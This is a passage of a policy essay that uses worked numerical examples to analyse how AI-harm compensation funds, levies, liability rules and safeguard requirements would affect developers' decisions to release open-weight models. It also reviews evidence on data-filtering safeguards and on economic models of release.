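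The developer compares its own gains after subtracting any charge. In the last two rows of the next table, the developer pays a vaccine-style tax of 3 on each open release in return for protection from lawsuits.

| Design | Closed | Open without safeguards | Open with safeguards | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 25 | 40 | 30 | Open without safeguards |
| Tax-funded scheme | 25 | 40 | 30 | Open without safeguards |
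| Levy of 10 on every developer | 15 | 30 | 20 | Open without safeguards |
| Charge of 20 on open releases | 25 | 20 | 10 | Closed |
| Charge equal to expected harm | 20 | −20 | 0 | Closed |
| Recourse only against developers who skipped reasonable safeguards | 25 | −20 | 30 | Open with safeguards |
| Protection for every release | 25 | 37 | 27 | Open without safeguards |
| Protection only with safeguards | 25 | −23 | 27 | Open with safeguards |

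Paying victims from general taxation does not affect a developer's decision to release weights. Neither does a levy of 10 on every developer, because the developer owes the same amount whatever it decides.

A charge of 20 on open releases leads the company to keep the model private. No flat charge could lead it to choose safeguards, because the charge adds the same amount to both open options and safeguards still cost another 10. The company publishes without safeguards if the charge is below 15 and keeps the model private if it is above 15.

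A charge equal to expected harm rewards safeguards, which reduce it from 60 to 30. But after paying the charge, the developer makes nothing from a safeguarded release, compared with 20 from selling access. The developer therefore keeps the model private, and society gets 40 instead of a possible 80.

Fault-based recourse works best here. The fund pays the victims, then recovers the full 60 from a developer that skipped reasonable safeguards and nothing from one that used them. Someone else still has to finance the 30 of harm that remains after a safeguarded release. The developer can't pay much of it, because any charge above 5 on safeguarded releases would make closure more profitable. A levy on every developer, closed or open, can raise money without changing which option is more profitable.

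### When the model is better kept private

Now suppose open release benefits others by only 20, perhaps because similar models are already free. The total for a closed release is still 40, but it falls to 20 for a safeguarded open release and to zero for an unsafeguarded one, so society does best if the model stays private. The developer's own figures haven't changed, so it makes the same choice as before under each design.

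| What the developer does | Designs that lead to it | Total if open release benefits others by 80 | Total if it benefits them by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open without safeguards | No fund, tax funding, levy on every developer, protection for every release | 60 | 0 |
| Closed | Charge of 20 on open releases, charge equal to harm | 40 | 40 |
| Open with safeguards | Fault-based recourse, protection only with safeguards | 80 | 20 |

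The charge equal to harm leads developers to the right decision about release, but fault-based recourse does not. Under fault-based recourse, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to ask whether the release was worth making. A court could correct this by treating the release itself as careless, which Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law allows, but it would have to weigh all the release's benefits and harms.

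A legislature rarely knows whether the outside benefits are large. With these figures, fault-based recourse does better on average than a full charge if the chance that they are large is more than one in three.

### Adding protection from lawsuits

If AI developers, like vaccine manufacturers, received liability protection in exchange for a tax, and faced no other conditions, the company in the example would pay the tax of 3 and publish its weights without safeguards. If the protection also required safeguards, the company would publish with them, because it would otherwise be liable for the full 60 of harm.

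The effect also depends on the law that the protection replaces. If that law were strict liability that victims could enforce, the company would start in the row for a charge equal to harm, where it keeps its model private. With outside benefits of 80, even unconditional protection would raise the total from 40 to 60, and conditional protection would raise it to 80. With outside benefits of 20, unconditional protection would reduce the total from 40 to zero.

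*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something close to the conditional version. Developers could opt into a system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over their users' misuse. A victim who lost her claim because of this protection would need a separate fund to get any compensation.

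Ball acknowledges that open weights fit this system poorly, since a developer couldn't guarantee its safeguards after release, and he says it is "unclear" how to resolve this. Certifying an open-weight model would therefore have to depend mostly on the developer's work before release, such as its choice of training data and its test results.

### Benefits that the developer can't charge for

The charge equal to harm fails in the first example because the developer pays for the harm it causes but isn't paid for most of the good it does. Ramakrishnan makes this a central objection to strict liability. He thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, which he compares to computers and the internet, because so much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer.

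The objection also applies to decisions other than whether to release a model openly. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to refuse far too many ordinary questions. It might also sell only to businesses, because some consumers are vulnerable. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law because a court can ask whether the benefits justified the risk.

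Supporters of strict liability have a reply from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case in which sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the owner's reward from using a dangerous machine won't cover the damage, its use is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". In the example, this test would compare the harm of 30 with the developer's gain of 30 and leave out the 80 that goes to everyone else.

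A better reply, from Shavell and Weil, is to keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits to others. Suppose the developer pays for all expected harm and receives half the value of those benefits.

| Outside benefit of open release | Closed | Open without safeguards | Open with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

The developer publishes with safeguards when the outside benefits are 80 and keeps the model private when they are 20, and both decisions are right. Any subsidy above a third of the outside benefits gives the same results, so officials wouldn't have to measure the benefits precisely.

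Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could run such a scheme, because a model has so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a general grant leaves the developer's incentives unchanged. Giving the company 50 regardless of what it did would make it richer, but it would still prefer to close the model. The subsidy therefore has to reward the conduct that benefits others.

That second objection is weaker for releases than for a model's behaviour. Officials could not subsidise every helpful answer about medicine, but publishing weights is a single public event, so they could pay a grant or reduce a levy when it happens. They would still have to judge which releases deserve the money, and every developer would claim that its own does.

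Developers can also capture more of the benefit themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that places commercial obligations on larger firms selling access to it, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. In the example, if licence fees moved slightly more than 20 of the 80 from users to the developer, the developer would publish with safeguards even if it had to pay for all the harm.

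### Putting a price on the harm

To set a charge equal to expected harm, officials need an estimate before the harm happens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula that they could apply to each kind of misuse:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

An exposure factor then adjusts the result for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model anyone can use through a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights. The last step is to subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

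Suppose officials expect 20,000 attempted voice frauds a year through a public API, with a 1 per cent success rate and an average loss of $10,000 per successful fraud. The expected harm is $2 million a year. An exposure factor of three for open weights raises it to $6 million, and subtracting the $1 million that thieves would have stolen without AI leaves a charge of $5 million. The charge would be $3 million with a factor of two and $7 million with a factor of four. Nobody has a good way to measure the factor before a model is released.

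Developers will also argue that criminals could have used another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "marginal risk" test, which counts only the risk that a release adds to existing risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, which suggests that the release gave people little they couldn't already get.

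But the safety report warns that small additions can accumulate. Suppose ten similar open models together cause 60 units of harm, and removing any one would reduce it by only 1 unit, because most criminals would switch to another. Charging each developer for its marginal harm would raise 10 units, leaving the fund 50 short. Dividing the 60 equally among them would cover the harm, but each developer would owe six times the harm its own release added.

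### Why the charge must be predictable before release

If a company publishes a model in 2027 and is billed in 2030 to compensate fraud victims, it can't take the model back. A charge that nobody expected in 2027 can influence only later releases by that company and others. To affect the first release, lawmakers have to set the rules beforehand, and the company has to believe that officials will enforce them.

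Fault-based recourse can lead a developer to use safeguards even if it recovers only part of the losses. The developer in the example gains 10 by skipping safeguards, so it will use them if it expects to repay more than a sixth of the 60 in harm. But if investigators could link only a tenth of the losses to its model, it would expect to repay 6 and would publish without safeguards.

Officials could avoid this problem by charging for missing safeguards at the time of release, when they know whose model it is, so nobody would have to trace any frauds. A surcharge of 12 on unsafeguarded releases would reduce the developer's gain from 40 to 28, less than the 30 it would earn with safeguards. The surcharge would work only if officials could check the safeguards in advance, and a developer abroad might refuse to pay.

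A developer can also delay publishing the weights, a step it cannot reverse. Ramakrishnan describes releases in which trusted researchers, or the operators of important computer systems, get access before the public so that they can look for dangers and repair weaknesses. Suppose officials think a safeguarded open release is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20 to society. Publishing at once is worth 50 on average, compared with 40 for keeping the model private. If a trial with early access could reveal the true value, officials could allow publication only if it was 80 and keep the model private otherwise, which would raise the average to 60. The trial would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the value to society by less than 10.

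A fund could encourage trials with selected users by charging developers less if they complete one before releasing the weights. A trial wouldn't reveal every risk, because selected users behave better than the criminals who download the model later.

### What safeguards cost and what they achieve

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on safeguards built in before release. It tests whether a model that has never read about dangerous biology is harder to make dangerous. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed relevant documents from the training data of some of them.

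The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, and about 92 per cent passed because they contained too few. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions, used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, but they performed about as well on unrelated subjects as the unfiltered model did.

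The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with the usual defences, which often fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those defences but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

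These results don't make a filtered model safe. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, since the people who built the test and its data spent more than $200,000. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a web search. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with such information.

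Filtering seems to work better for specific knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people. It would do little to protect the pensioner, because a voice model doesn't need secret knowledge to copy her grandson's voice. The developer could limit the public version to a few fixed voices, but many honest users want to copy other voices, and later training might restore that ability.

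Moonshot tried a similar approach in October 2026 with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the practice tasks used for further training, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

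| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The safeguard appears to have made Kimi K3.1 Pro only slightly less useful to honest programmers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. The safeguard also reduced hacking ability only modestly. The released model still solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor, and the safeguard removed only a sixth of the improvement between the two versions.

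Moonshot made these cuts even though no compensation fund rewarded it for doing so. It faced other pressures, including an American accusation that it had used banned chips. China also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the release, though Moonshot must have made its training decisions earlier. A developer's safeguards are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a charge.

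Both cases show that "reasonable safeguards" would be hard to define. A fund might count Moonshot's filtering as reasonable because it worked at little cost, or as inadequate because the model could still solve four-fifths of the tasks. The fund would also have to decide whether to expect the same filtering from a developer that had already finished training and would have to retrain its model to do it properly.

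Recourse based on fault can also discourage testing. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks, because a bad result could become evidence against them. A fund could reduce this incentive by requiring specified tests and treating any test a developer doesn't run as a missing safeguard.

### What economic models of open release predict

Economists have studied why companies give models away, though mostly as a business decision. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, imagine a developer that chooses how open to make a model, from zero to one. Another company then pays to fine-tune it for a particular use. In simplified form, the developer's payoff is:

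*(reputation × openness + revenue share × (1 − openness)) × final performance − costs − any penalty*

A more open model earns its developer less direct revenue but a better reputation, and it shifts some running costs to users. Without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed because they can sell access without outside help. Developers of weaker models choose partial openness so that other companies will improve those models.

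Qiu and colleagues then add a penalty for models that fall short of an official standard of openness, since the EU's AI Act gives open-source models some legal exemptions. Whether a bigger penalty or a stricter standard affects the release more depends on the model's initial quality. A levy on open weights would instead discourage openness. If it applied from a fixed level of openness, developers would have a reason to stay just below that level, perhaps by making people apply for the weights.

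*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares the faster improvement that comes from outside contributions with the immediate income from selling access. In its data on major releases, a 10-point quality lead over the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, is associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the likelihood of open release. The largest technology companies are more likely to publish weights than other for-profit firms.

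Habibi's theory predicts that medium-sized firms will be the most open, where a firm's size is its share of the products that could use the model. This is because a small firm needs the income now, and a firm that owned most of those products could improve the model by itself. Even the largest technology companies own only a modest share, because language models have so many uses.

A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve more customers has another reason to publish its weights, because it gives up less by letting others host the model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A charge would have to be larger to make such a company keep its weights closed.

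Neither economic model includes harm to outsiders. Qiu and colleagues model a game between a developer and the company that fine-tunes its AI model, and Habibi models a firm that maximises its own profit. Their work helps predict whether a charge will change a developer's release decision, but it can't show whether the charge would make society better off.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts harm to others. Its model compares closed access, early access for defenders, and open release with or without safeguards, and it includes a loss from being unable to recall released weights. Safeguards reduce misuse by a fraction called deterrence and reduce the benefit to defenders by a fraction called friction.

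Friction could change the ranking in the invented example, where the safeguards halve the harm without reducing the benefit to others. If the safeguards made the model a quarter less useful to everyone else, that benefit would fall from 80 to 60, and the two open releases would be equally good for society. Requiring still more restrictive safeguards would then be worse than requiring none.

### Objections to charging for release

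Some critics fear that any charge would leave the public with fewer open models. Charges that fall only on open releases probably would, and that would be a loss. Habibi found that research by language-model specialists increased after Meta published the weights of its LLaMA model. Ramakrishnan adds that open models with hacking skills may sometimes help defenders more than attackers, though he considers the overall balance an open question. A charge should still stop releases that do more harm than good. The critics' objection is strongest against flat charges, which also stop useful, well-safeguarded releases, and weakest against a levy that closed developers pay too.

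Another objection is that charges would concentrate the market in a few companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, of which only 30 offer the chips used for advanced AI. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only practical alternative to sending data to a foreign company. If a charge on open releases made those models scarcer, their users would become more dependent on American or Chinese providers.

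Companies that sell closed models would benefit from such a charge, and Habibi's theory suggests that a firm with a large quality lead may want to slow its open rivals. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which earns money by selling access to its models, expects a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models. Altman may well be right, but lawmakers should be wary if a closed developer supports a levy that only its competitors would pay. A levy on all developers, with recourse against careless ones, gives closed developers much less of an advantage.

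Developers might also move abroad, or users might switch to models from countries without a levy. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can drive people towards foreign providers and unsupervised channels. The evidence comes mainly from limits on advanced chips, including an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. A levy is milder than a ban, and smuggling chips is much harder than downloading a file, so this evidence doesn't show how many users would switch.

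The risk is still serious for a country acting alone. If a domestic company closed its model and everyone switched to a similar foreign one, the country would lose the developer's income without reducing the harm. A charge on local computing or commercial use would still raise money for victims, but it would give foreign developers little reason to add safeguards unless it was lower for models that had them. The discount could also attract commercial users to the safer models.

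Finally, a developer might treat the charge as the price of publishing a dangerous model and stop asking whether it ought to publish. This danger is greatest when officials set the charge too low. If they estimated every harm in the example at a sixth of its true size, the developer would owe 10 for an unsafeguarded release and still earn 30 after paying. It would earn 25 from a safeguarded release and slightly less than that from keeping the model closed, so it would publish without safeguards.

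Lawmakers can reduce this danger by keeping the charge separate from permission to release. Drivers pay for insurance and still may not drive drunk. Similarly, a regulator could still forbid a release that could kill thousands of people, even if the developer pays into a fund. Money can replace the pensioner's savings but can't undo deaths, so paying the charge should not give a developer the right to cause them.
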